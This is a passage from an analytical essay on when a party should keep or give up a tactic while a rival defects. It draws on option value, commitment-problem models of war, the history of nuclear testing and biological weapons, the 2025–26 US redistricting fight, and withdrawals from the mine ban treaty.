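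If the assumptions are reversed, the party can stop using the tactic after a round, limiting the damage to 1 point, but loses the tactic for good if it waits. Using it now is worth (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and waiting is worth nothing, so the party should act at once, even though the payoffs have hardly changed.

| What the party can undo | Value of using the tactic now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| **Either choice** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
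| **Only waiting** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Only using the tactic** | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Neither choice** | 1 | 0 |

Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo. Keeping a weapon is often easier to undo than scrapping it, since its owner can scrap it next year but may need years to rebuild it. But if keeping it leads a rival to build a similar weapon and never give it up, that choice is hard to undo as well. Using a weapon, rather than just keeping it, may end a norm that took decades to form. Where both the norm and the tactic are hard to restore, "keeping options open" doesn't settle the choice, and the party has to compare the two losses.

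The argument also depends on how the party learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considered the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and showed that the argument for waiting can then disappear. His example was releasing genetically modified organisms. A party that wants to know how its rival would respond to retaliation may be in the same position, since it may learn very little about that from years of restraint. In the example, waiting without learning is worth 0.5 and acting now is worth at least 1.

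### When the rival is growing stronger

Fearon's explanation of preventive war shows why a rival's promise not to exploit any advantage it gains while the other side holds back may be worthless, even if both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid a fight. Restraint would be much safer for the side holding back if it had a promise it could trust.

In his model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every round. State A is growing stronger. It makes a demand each round, and state B either accepts the demand or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first round and p₂, which is higher, in every later round. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and war costs B an amount c. To avoid a war in the first round, A can offer B that round's entire prize. It can't credibly offer much afterwards, because from the second round it will be strong enough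 to demand more, and B will be too weak to refuse. B does better by attacking immediately when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears an attack less than the peace it will have to accept. He illustrates this with Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't produce the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

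Very small shifts can satisfy his condition. With δ = 0.95 and a war cost of 1, B should attack in the first round if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 53%. The threshold is so low partly because A makes all the demands. In later rounds A will leave B with no more than B could get by fighting, so B gains almost nothing by putting off the war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks when even the best credible offer fails. The rising state can offer this round's whole prize and, in later rounds, everything except what it could secure for itself by fighting. If that is still less than the declining state can get by fighting now, no bargain can prevent the fight. This happens when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by force.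 If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ, the condition for very patient states is

Δ(1 − d) > d.

At δ = 0.95, with even odds and a fight that destroys 10% of the prize, the declining state should fight only if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than about 14 percentage points in one round. The whole stream of prizes is worth 20, so fighting now gives the declining state 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9. If the rival's chance is about to jump from 50% to 80%, the best credible offer is worth 1 + 0.95 × (20 − 14.4) = 6.3, and the declining state should fight. If the same increase takes ten rounds, at 3 percentage points a round, the best credible offers are worth 10.9, and it should wait. The rival ends up equally strong in both cases, but a slow rise gives it time to compensate the declining state.

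How much fighting would destroy matters as much as how fast the rival gains strength. If patient states start with even odds of winning and fighting would destroy at least a third of the prize, no increase in the rival's strength is large enough to meet Powell's condition.

Concessions can shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But the prospect of further demands isn't enough to make war rational. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of land makes its new owner slightly stronger. The weaker state keeps giving up land without fighting because no single piece is worth a war. It may fight, however, if one piece,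 such as a mountain pass, would make its new owner much stronger. For a political party, the equivalent might be the seat that gives its rival enough votes to amend the constitution.

Restraint itself also shifts power when striking first is an advantage, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first. Powell shows that the same condition applies: if attacking raises each side's chance of winning by f and being attacked lowers it by f, bargaining between patient states breaks down when 2f(1 − d) > d. If war destroys 10% (d = 0.1), an f of 6 percentage points is enough. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a related argument about states racing to build superintelligent AI, and identifies the commitment problem as the larger source of danger.

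In these models, early retaliation is justified only if it can secure something lasting. Powell assumes that each side can use force to lock in an expected share of all future prizes. A new Maryland map in 2025 would have won Democrats one seat at most, and it could not have stopped Texas from using its new map or other states from drawing their own. So even a large and sudden Republican gain would not have given the Maryland Senate a case for preventive action in Powell's sense. A party that could stop its rival from entrenching itself would have a much better argument for retaliating early.

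Fearon mentions two ways out of the problem. The rising side can hand over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others gain territory in compensation. The second way would be for the declining side to commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, but it can't bind itself to do that. If it could, its bargaining position would not get worse in the second round, and it would have no reason to fight in the first.

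## Weapons programmes and the return of lapsed capabilities

The formula for what restraint sacrifices includes the restoration lag, the time needed to restore a lapsed capability, and weapons programmes provide some of the few real figures for it. Governments have stopped testing or making certain weapons for years while a rival continued, or resumed without warning. Some governments later went back to the tactic, while others decided they could do without it.

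### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the two sides negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union continued testing until early November, and then neither country tested for almost three years, although no treaty required them to stop.

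On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of 45 nuclear tests in 65 days, including the largest explosion any country has ever set off. President Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing on 5 September, and the first American test took place in Nevada on 15 September. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union, when it set off a medium-sized explosion near Christmas Island in the Pacific (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*).

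After 1958, the United States dismantled most of its infrastructure for nuclear testing, both in Nevada and in the Pacific, according to John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Foster wrote this in his foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a history by a scientist who had helped to run the tests. He described the return to testing as "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". The military task force that had run the Pacific tests shrank from early 1959 and no longer existed when Kennedy needed it. The planners also needed an island to test from, and Christmas Island was under British control.

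Kennedy spent part of the eight months deciding whether to resume atmospheric tests, so not all of the delay was time needed to restore the capability. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first offered to refrain from such tests, and Kennedy did not announce until 2 November that the United States would prepare for them. The first test took place a little under six months later.

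The Soviet Union and the United States had gone without testing for the same length of time, so disuse alone can't explain why the Soviet Union resumed with 45 tests and the United States with a few small underground ones. The Soviet Union had prepared before it resumed. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of State Department documents, includes an estimate by Herbert Scoville of the CIA that Soviet design work had gone on vigorously since 1958 and that logistical preparations had begun in the spring of 1961. He estimated that those preparations took three to six months, which isn't much faster than the American return to atmospheric testing. Time's *The Atom* reported a longer estimate of at least a year. The Soviet Union may therefore have needed as long as the United States to prepare, or longer, but it did so in secret while the United States was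 still holding back. A country that resumes only in retaliation has to make its preparations after its rival has already defected.

Underground tests were a partial substitute in the meantime. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the same meeting as Scoville that testing underground effectively and fast enough would be hard. Time wrote that few in Washington doubted the American lead had been badly cut. But the Soviet Union didn't gain a lasting advantage. The United States carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year, and in 1963 both countries signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

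### Paying to stay ready

The memory of 1961 shaped the terms on which Washington accepted that treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support depend on four safeguards: the government would continue to test underground, keep its weapons laboratories strong, improve its ability to detect foreign tests, and stay ready to resume testing in the environments where the treaty banned it. The last of these, Safeguard C, was meant to shorten the delay in restarting such tests if the Soviet Union resumed them again.

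Ogle wrote his history at the suggestion of the man who led the Safeguard C programme, as background for anyone who might have to resume atmospheric testing. The promise to stay ready for this was still in force in 1985, but by then Foster judged that underground testing maintained only a small fraction of the capability that atmospheric tests would require.

The United States also ended underground nuclear tests in 1992, the year after a Soviet moratorium. In 1993, President Clinton set a new standard that the country should be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), a report to Congress, gives estimates for several kinds of test. The table adds a requirement that the Biden administration set in 2022.

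| Kind of test | Time from the president's order |
|---|---|
| **Very simple, to send a political message** | 6–10 months |
| **A weapon from the stockpile, with limited instruments (2022 requirement)** | Within 36 months |
| **Fully instrumented, to investigate a fault in the stockpile** | 24–36 months |
| **For the development of a new capability** | Up to 60 months |

The estimates come from a task force that included the directors of the three national weapons laboratories. The task force assumed that the president had declared an emergency, waived safety and environmental rules where necessary, and found the money. Without those assumptions, the shortest figure is too optimistic. Even if they hold, a treaty from the 1970s requires 200 days' notice of a test, more than six months. Officials still used the main figures in October 2025, when Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence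 Monitor Vol. 29 No. 38* reported 24 to 36 months for a test and six to ten months for a simple one.

These figures overstate how much the country has lost through restraint. When it was testing regularly, it normally needed about 18 months to develop and carry out a test, and often longer if the test was complex. A fully instrumented test would now take 24 to 36 months, so the lapse has added roughly 6 to 18 months.

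Readiness has also risen and fallen with spending. In the first years after 1992, officials were confident of the 24-to-36-month range because the people and equipment were still in place. Later reviews found that even a fairly simple test would more likely take 36 months, because staff had left and some equipment had deteriorated. Congress provided money from 2003, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, updated old test plans, replaced expired parts, repaired instruments and retrained the scientists who used them. By 2006 it had returned to what the Department of Energy called a solid 24 months. Funding then fell, and test readiness has had no separate budget since 2010.

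In this case, three years of dedicated spending shortened the lag by up to a year. A party that wants to keep a tactic available has to decide whether it is worth paying every year for something it may never use. Some of the upkeep is a by-product of other work. The NNSA carries out underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, mainly to check that the warheads still work, and these employ many of the same specialists that a full test would need. It had carried out 34 of them by August 2025. Scheber (2025), who wants guaranteed two-year readiness, has proposed holding money in escrow so that preparations could start as soon as the president gives the order.

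Much of the remaining lag comes from legal requirements. A 2012 study by the National Academies found that complying with environmental, health and safety rules would take up more of the response time than restoring equipment. A president who thinks a test is urgent can shorten that part of the lag by waiving many of the rules, but retired staff are harder to replace.

### Knowledge that depends on practice

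The Department of Energy told Congress in 2011 that it had no funded programme to train successors to the key people who had run nuclear tests, and no way to fully evaluate those successors once trained. An engineer who was 30 at the last American test, in 1992, was 64 in 2026.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had explained why this might matter in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down in formulas and drawings, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job alongside someone who already knows how. Weapons designers told them that much of the work was judgement. For example, designers had learned how far to trust a computer model by comparing predictions with test results over years.

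The practical knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons dies with the people who have it unless they train successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped for a generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have the documents but would have to work out much of the craft for itself. They thought a ban on testing could start this process even if the weapons remained.

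Ogle's book illustrates the difficulty. He spent almost eight years on it, interviewing more than 70 people and collecting a huge number of documents. He meant to end with a chapter called "Lessons Learned", but when he died in 1984 his editors couldn't find an outline of it and weren't sure whose lessons he had in mind.

The best-known test of the argument is Fogbank, the code name for a classified material used in the W76 warhead, which American submarines carry. The government made Fogbank until the late 1980s and then closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided to refurbish the warheads, which required more of it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The NNSA considered a substitute but chose Fogbank, partly because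 it had made the material before and expected to manage it again.

The NNSA had to build a new plant, and when the engineers followed the old process, the product was not good enough. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 but was ready about a year late. Solving the production problem cost nearly $70 million, and the NNSA spent another $23 million on an alternative material in case that effort failed.

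Los Alamos later reported that the original process had depended on a property of the raw material that nobody had noticed at the time. Modern suppliers delivered a slightly different material, so the same steps no longer gave the same result. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that written instructions aren't enough, but it complicates their explanation, because the retired workers didn't have the missing knowledge either. Better records or a few veterans on call might therefore not have prevented the failure. Continuous production probably would have, because workers would have noticed when the change in material spoiled a batch.

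The usual counter-argument is that rebuilding is faster than inventing. A country that once had a capability knows it can work, and usually still has some records, samples and experienced people. Fogbank also fits this view. The engineers had old material to compare with the new, and they came to understand the process better than its inventors had. The year's delay and $70 million were a minor setback in a refurbishment programme that cost billions.

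Some historical evidence supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. The United States built its first bomb in about three years. Britain, France and China all took longer from the start of their programmes, although they knew that a bomb was possible, and Soviet spies had even obtained an American design. But those countries were also building laboratories and industries they had never had, often with less money, so their experience is a better guide for a newcomer than for a country returning to weapons work. The NNSA's recovery between 2003 and 2006 is a closer comparison for a returning country, and it went fairly quickly because many of the people who had run tests were still available.

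So the counter-argument is strong for a gap of a few years and weaker for one that lasts longer than a career. It also concerns average speed, and Fogbank shows that individual cases can vary. The NNSA expected an easy return because it had succeeded before, and nobody could have predicted which forgotten detail would cause the trouble. A party estimating how long it would take to restore a capability should probably add a margin, particularly if it hasn't practised.

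### Testing policy after October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", and that the process would begin immediately. Breaking Defense's *US nuclear arsenal currently safe reliable STRATCOM nominee* (2025) reported that the next day the officer nominated to lead Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told senators he wouldn't presume the president meant nuclear explosions.

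In March 2026, five months after the order, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a Senate committee that the administration had "made no decision" on what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground explosions, but said that internal discussions had not included atmospheric ones (Landay and Lewis, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, 2026). That same week, a nominee to head US nuclear forces said he saw no need for warhead tests (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). Members of Congress raised the subject again at hearings in April and May (Congressional Research Service, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, 2026).

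The explosion in Nevada that the NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 was chemical and was meant to improve the detection of other countries' small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to secret tests that China is allegedly conducting.

DiNanno said that Russia and China had secretly carried out small explosive tests, and that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both governments deny the tests, and some experts have challenged the evidence. If the charge is true, the United States is the only one of the three holding back.

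Even then, retaliation could leave the United States worse off. It has carried out 1,054 tests by its own count and has the best computer models. In 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada said that China and Russia would probably follow an American test and had more to gain from testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. The experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would use the opportunity to catch up. On this view, the United States is worse off if everyone resumes full testing than if it holds back while its rivals carry out a few small tests in secret. Ferguson objected to a new Maryland map on similar grounds.

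Advocates of testing reply that ageing warheads and new designs need a real explosion to prove that they work. The heads of the laboratories and of Strategic Command assess the stockpile every year, and it was certified reliable for 2025–26 without one. Experiments and computer models are a good substitute for testing when the United States needs technical data, but it has no equally good substitute for the political message of an explosion. The Department of Energy wrote in 2011 that, barring an unforeseen fault in the stockpile, the only remaining purpose of staying ready to test was to answer another country's test and show that the deterrent still worked. That purpose requires only the very simple test, which has the shortest lag in the table.

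### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States went much further with biological weapons by destroying them. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would renounce all deadly and incapacitating biological weapons and limit its research to defensive measures such as immunisation. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) traces the reasons for his decision.

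Some of the pressure came from outside the military. Other governments condemned the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and 5,000 scientists signed a petition for a review of policy. Accidents and controversies over chemical weapons at home added to the pressure. The military case for keeping biological weapons was also weak. Field trials had given the army more confidence that the weapons could work on a large scale, but the president's science advisers found them slow, unreliable and unpredictable, with a short shelf life and little use on the battlefield. In November, the National Security Council concluded that their "military retaliatory value" was not great.

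Officials also worried that other countries would acquire them. A 1964 CIA report had found that even many less developed states would face few obstacles. Few countries could match the vast US nuclear arsenal, but the United States would lose much of that advantage if cheap weapons of mass destruction became common. A norm against them would protect it.

Nixon kept the two alternatives to biological weapons. The nuclear arsenal was unaffected, and the council wanted a strong chemical capability, partly for deterrence. He promised not to use chemical weapons first but kept the stocks. In July 1971, the United States began destroying its biological stocks and converting their facilities, with wide press coverage. Of the ways to give up a tactic, this was the most binding, though the country kept its defensive research and some of the related expertise.

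The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). From the early 1970s, a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, provided cover for much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the programme's scale, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

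The United States had destroyed its weapons, while the Soviet Union had cheated on a large scale for almost twenty years. Critics of unilateral disarmament warn about this situation. A Russian academic later said in an interview that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them.

Yet the United States did not rebuild, and there is little sign that the lack of biological weapons hurt it. It could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, a far more serious threat than a biological response. American biological weapons wouldn't have exposed the secret Soviet laboratories or prevented the leak at Sverdlovsk. Vaccines, intelligence and inspections were more useful against those dangers.

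The formula for a party's loss can include such alternatives. Suppose a substitute recovers a share σ of what the lost tactic would have recovered in each round. The party then loses 1 − σ points a round instead of 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, a party that permanently loses a tactic loses 20 points in total if it has no substitute, but only 2 if a substitute recovers nine tenths as much. A party with good substitutes can therefore accept even a permanent loss, and needn't spend much on keeping the old tactic ready.

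σ depends on the kind of defection, though. A nuclear threat is believable as an answer to an attack that kills a whole city. It is less believable after a small attack that the other side denies, and it is no answer at all to the mere possession of weapons. In that last case, biological weapons would have been no better, so the United States lost nothing by not having them. A country without nuclear weapons that gave up biological ones in 1969 would have had a much lower σ against a large attack.

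Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. The United States also stopped producing them in 1969, but it kept its stocks and resumed production in 1987. By then the Soviet Union had a large chemical arsenal, and the Reagan administration argued that the ageing American stocks no longer deterred it. The administration had been ready to resume production several years earlier, but Congress had refused to fund it. The government still valued chemical weapons for retaliation in kind, but it had judged biological weapons nearly useless and did not resume making them.

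The two cases also differ in law, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to substitutes. Making chemical weapons was still legal in 1987, but the 1972 convention forbade the United States to make biological ones. A government that wanted them back would have had to leave the treaty or break it.

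## Legal bans and how they are undone when a rival defects

When a party has outlawed a tactic for itself, how long it takes to restore the tactic depends on who must approve the repeal, how many times, and what must happen between votes. The 2025–26 contest over US congressional districts shows how much these procedures matter, because several Democratic states wanted to respond to the same Republican maps but had different rules.

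### Gerrymanders and commissions

Each member of the US House represents one district, and in most states the legislature draws the lines. A legislature that wants to help its own party can *pack* opposing voters into a few districts, which they win by huge margins, or *crack* them by spreading them over many districts, where they fall short. Suppose party A has 55% of the voters in a state with ten equal districts. If it packs its opponents into three districts where A gets only 20% of the vote, it wins the other seven with 70% each. If it spreads its own voters evenly instead, it wins all ten with 55%, but a six-point swing against it would lose it all ten. Americans call a map that backfires like this a *dummymander*.

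Reformers have tried to stop gerrymandering by having a commission outside the legislature's control draw the districts. California voters adopted this system for congressional districts in 2010, and Virginia voters did so in 2020. Both states wrote the commission into their constitutions, so the legislature can't override it with an ordinary law.

Texas had no such ban. Governor Greg Abbott called a special session on 9 July 2025 and signed the new map only 51 days later, on 29 August, even though Democratic legislators left the state for a time to prevent a vote. A federal court blocked the map in November as a racial gerrymander, but the US Supreme Court let Texas use it.

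The map could give Republicans five more seats. Other states followed. As of June 2026, according to WTOP News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), new maps in eight states might win Republicans up to 16 seats, while new maps in California and Utah might win Democrats up to six.

### California: one vote and a referendum

California needed a constitutional amendment to redraw its map because the 2010 rule was itself an amendment, as Ballotpedia's *California voters approve new congressional map for use through 2030* explains. Passing an amendment takes only one two-thirds vote in each house and then approval by a majority of voters. The legislature called a special election, so it didn't have to wait for the regular one in 2026.

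The measure, Proposition 50, qualified for the ballot on 21 August 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 50 becomes the 10th most expensive ballot measure*. About 64% of voters approved it on 4 November, 75 days later. Texas, which had no ban to undo, took only 24 days less. California started eight days before Abbott signed the Texas map, when his intention was already public, so it lost no time waiting for the defection to become final.

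Proposition 50 suspended the ban without abolishing it. The new districts apply through 2030, and the California Secretary of State's voter guide says the commission will draw maps again from 2031. Politicians will have to win another statewide vote to keep the power to draw districts after that.

Restoring the tactic was expensive. Supporters had raised $121.8 million by 27 October (Ballotpedia), or about $24 million for each of the five seats they hoped to gain. Opponents reported another $84.5 million by 3 November (California Secretary of State, 2025).

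A year later, Democrats won all five seats, according to projections in The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?*. But Democrats gained more than 40 seats nationwide and might have won some of these five under the old map, so each seat gained from the new map probably cost more than $24 million. The five seats also didn't decide control of the House. The day after the election, CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* estimated that Democrats would hold 251 to 268 seats, with 218 needed for a majority. But nobody could have been sure of such a margin in 2025, and the new map was partly insurance against a close result.

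### Virginia: two votes with an election between them

Virginia's procedure is slower. The legislature must approve an amendment twice, with an election for its lower house, the House of Delegates, in between, and then the voters decide. Kelsey (2026), writing for the state Supreme Court's majority in *Scott v. McDougle*, explains that this lets voters express a view twice, first by electing the delegates who will cast the second vote and later by voting on the amendment itself.

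Democrats wanted to suspend the commission until after the 2030 census and replace a map that had elected six Democrats and five Republicans with one designed to elect ten Democrats and one Republican. The legislature approved the amendment on 31 October 2025, four days before the election, and again in January. Voters passed it by 1,604,276 to 1,499,393, or 51.7%, on 21 April 2026, 172 days after the legislature first approved it.

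On 8 May the court declared the result void by four votes to three. Early voting had begun on 19 September, and more than 1.3 million people had voted before the legislature first approved the amendment. The majority held that an election includes early voting, so the first approval had come after the election began. Ballotpedia's *Virginia Supreme Court voids election results for Virginia redistricting referendum* (2026) also sets out the dissent, which argued that state law defines a general election as a single day, so four days' notice was enough.

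A six-week delay therefore became a two-year delay. On the majority's reading, Virginia's Democrats had to act by 19 September, three weeks after Abbott signed the Texas map. The next House of Delegates election is in November 2027, so a new amendment can't affect a congressional election before 2028.

They also spent the money before they knew whether the repeal was lawful. The main group in favour had raised over $64 million by mid-April, according to Fox News' *Soros-linked dark money network fuels Virginia redistricting push backed by national Democrats* (2026), roughly three times as much as the main group against. The Republicans who had sued asked the court to rule before the referendum, partly to avoid wasting everyone's effort. The state's lawyers replied that a 1912 precedent required the court to wait, and the court agreed.

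Virginia's campaign, at $16 million for each of the four seats at stake, looked cheaper than California's, at $24.4 million per seat. Once the legal risk is included, it was cheaper only if the amendment had more than about a 66% chance of surviving in court (16 ÷ 24.4). A party estimating the cost of restoring a tactic should divide it by the chance that the repeal will stand.

Virginia still used its old map in November 2026. Democrats won at least seven of the eleven seats and Republicans won two, with two still too close to call the next day. Democrats gained at least one seat without a new map, though fewer than the four they had hoped for.

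### Where the bans held

New York's Democrats had to wait even longer, because two separately elected legislatures must approve an amendment there. The first approval came on 3 June 2026, and the new legislature can give the second in 2027, with a referendum the same year. The nine months between the Texas map and the first approval caused no delay, because the second vote had to wait for the November 2026 election. A party in this position gains nothing by holding its first vote early, as long as it meets the deadline. The Democrats might still have gained a seat in 2026 through a lawsuit, but the US Supreme Court set aside the lower court's order that would have helped them.

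Supporters of a new map in Colorado hoped to win three more seats for Democrats in 2028, but in June 2026 the state's highest court blocked their ballot measures because Colorado limits each measure to one subject. Washington state's Democratic governor said he would support redrawing its map if his party won the large majorities needed to amend the state constitution. In November the party won such a majority in the lower house but fell three seats short in the upper house. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, had been open to a referendum but dropped the idea after the election, citing the maps that had backfired elsewhere.

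Legal limits held back Republicans too. In September 2025, Missouri's legislature passed a map targeting one Democratic seat, but opponents collected more than 300,000 signatures for a referendum, and the courts kept the old districts in place until the vote. In November 2026, about 62% of voters rejected the new map. Utah voters passed an anti-gerrymandering law in 2018, and a judge later used it to reject the Republican legislature's map and choose one with a Democratic-leaning district, which Democrats won by 47 points. Republicans petitioned to put a repeal on the ballot, but the petition failed because too many people withdrew their signatures.

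Voters approved Democratic retaliation in California, Virginia and Maryland, and voters in Missouri rejected a Republican map that was part of the original offensive. California and Maryland are strongly Democratic, so their results are weak evidence of what voters think of retaliation in general. Missouri usually votes Republican, so its result is more surprising. A referendum makes the process slower and more expensive, but it may hinder a party that defects first more than one that can say it is responding.

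### Majorities that held back

Some legislatures chose not to redraw their maps when they could have. Indiana's Republicans held seven of the state's nine U.S. House seats and could have tried for all nine. President Trump pressed them to redraw the map and threatened to support challengers against those who refused. The state's lower house passed a new map on 5 December 2025, but the Senate rejected it six days later, with 21 Republicans joining all ten Democrats.

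Five of the seven Republican senators who opposed the map and sought renomination in 2026 lost their primaries. Rejecting the map did not clearly hurt the party. Democrats kept their two seats in November and won a third from the Republicans, but the rejected map would have divided Democratic Indianapolis among several districts, which could have put more Republican seats at risk in a year with such a large swing.

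Redistricting remained legal in Indiana after the state declined to do it, and several of the people who had blocked it lost their primaries. That might have made a new map more likely, but the November results made one less attractive. Governor Mike Braun, who had called for redistricting in 2025, said after the election that he didn't expect legislators to revive it in the next session.

Georgia shows how a party can lose the ability to use a tactic without banning it. Republicans controlled the state's legislature and governorship in May 2026, when Governor Brian Kemp called a special session for July to draw a map that might have gained them at least one seat for 2028. Hours before the session was to start, the speaker of the House said legislators would not take up redistricting, citing a lawsuit over an earlier map. A Democrat won the governorship in November, and Kemp declined to call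 another session before she took office. From January 2027 she can veto a new map, so the Republicans' next chance may be years away.

In the model of a game whose state changes over time, the tactic was available in both Indiana and Georgia while the majority held back. It remained available in Indiana but lapsed in Georgia after an election that was about many other issues. A party whose tactic depends on holding office should include the chance of losing office in the risk that the tactic will become unavailable, even if its restraint has nothing to do with the loss.

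### The argument over commissions

Ken Martin, the chair of the Democratic National Committee, argued for matching the Republicans. He hoped California's vote would have "a chilling effect" on other Republican states, and promised to "respond in kind each and every step of the way" if it did not (WTOP News' *What's next in the national redistricting fight* (2025)). In Virginia, Barack Obama urged people to vote yes to "level the playing field" (Fox News' *Dark money floods Virginia ahead of redistricting vote* (2026)). The National Democratic Redistricting Committee, which had once campaigned for independent commissions, was another supporter.

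There is little sign that California's vote deterred other states from redrawing their maps. Indiana's Senate refused to adopt a new map five weeks later, but nothing links the two decisions. Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama all adopted new maps in the spring of 2026, after the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act. Maryland and New York then began to prepare their own. This looks more like two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn than like successful deterrence.

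The argument for a level field doesn't depend on deterrence. Before other states acted, the Californian and Texan maps were each expected to move five seats, which would have cancelled out. But Democrats held four of the five Texas targets, according to NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026), partly because many Latino voters who had moved towards Trump in 2024 moved back. A state that retaliates has to rely on forecasts, because its own map is already in use by the time it learns that a rival's expected gain didn't happen.

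The best-known defender of California's commission was Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was governor when voters created it. He called Proposition 50 a scam, and he and other opponents said Democrats were tearing up the state constitution while claiming to defend democracy (IVN, 2025). Charles Munger Jr., who had helped pay for the measure that created the commission, gave $33 million to defend it.

The Congressional Leadership Fund, a political action committee that Republican leaders in Congress control, gave even more, $42 million (KPBS's *The campaign over Gavin Newsom's maps is one of California's most expensive* (2025)). The donation illustrates a difficulty with unilateral bans, though it doesn't make Schwarzenegger's argument wrong. Once a party has bound itself, its rival has a reason to spend money on keeping it bound. The cost of restoring the tactic therefore depends partly on how much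 the rival will spend to prevent repeal.

The harm to a state's own voters is a better argument for keeping commissions. Kelsey noted that about 47% of Virginia voters had supported one party in the last congressional election, and that under the new map the party could expect one seat in eleven, or 9%. Those voters were not responsible for the Texas map. Supporters of retaliation answer that voters in Texas had lost representation too, and that what matters is the balance in the House as a whole. The two sides disagree about whether to judge fairness within each state or across the country, which evidence about seats won't settle.

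An expiry date meets part of the objection. According to Virginia Public Access Project's *2026 Congressional Redistricting*, the wording on Virginia's ballot promised that the normal process would resume after the 2030 census, much as California's measure did. The amendment also tied the new power to redistricting by other states, a kind of trigger that a later section examines. But the precedent remains even with an expiry date, because California's politicians now know that they can suspend the commission in 75 days and could ask voters to do it again in the 2030s. Opponents could also reverse the change before it expires, through a proposed initiative, described by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, that would bring back the commission's 2021 map from 2028.

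### Treaties with an exit clause

State constitutions usually include a procedure for amendment, but not one for setting aside a rule when a rival misbehaves. Arms treaties often let a government withdraw without the other parties' consent, by giving notice and waiting for a fixed period. Its options on the day it leaves depend on what the treaty let it keep and prepare.

The 1997 mine ban convention bars its members from using, developing, producing or stockpiling anti-personnel mines, apart from a small number for training in detection and clearance. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines by 2016. Russia never joined, so the convention was a form of unilateral restraint for its neighbours from the start.

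After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of those neighbours decided they wanted mines again. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's government announced its plan to withdraw two weeks later. The five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities, and each country then had to give six months' notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The process took between nine and eleven months from first announcement to exit.

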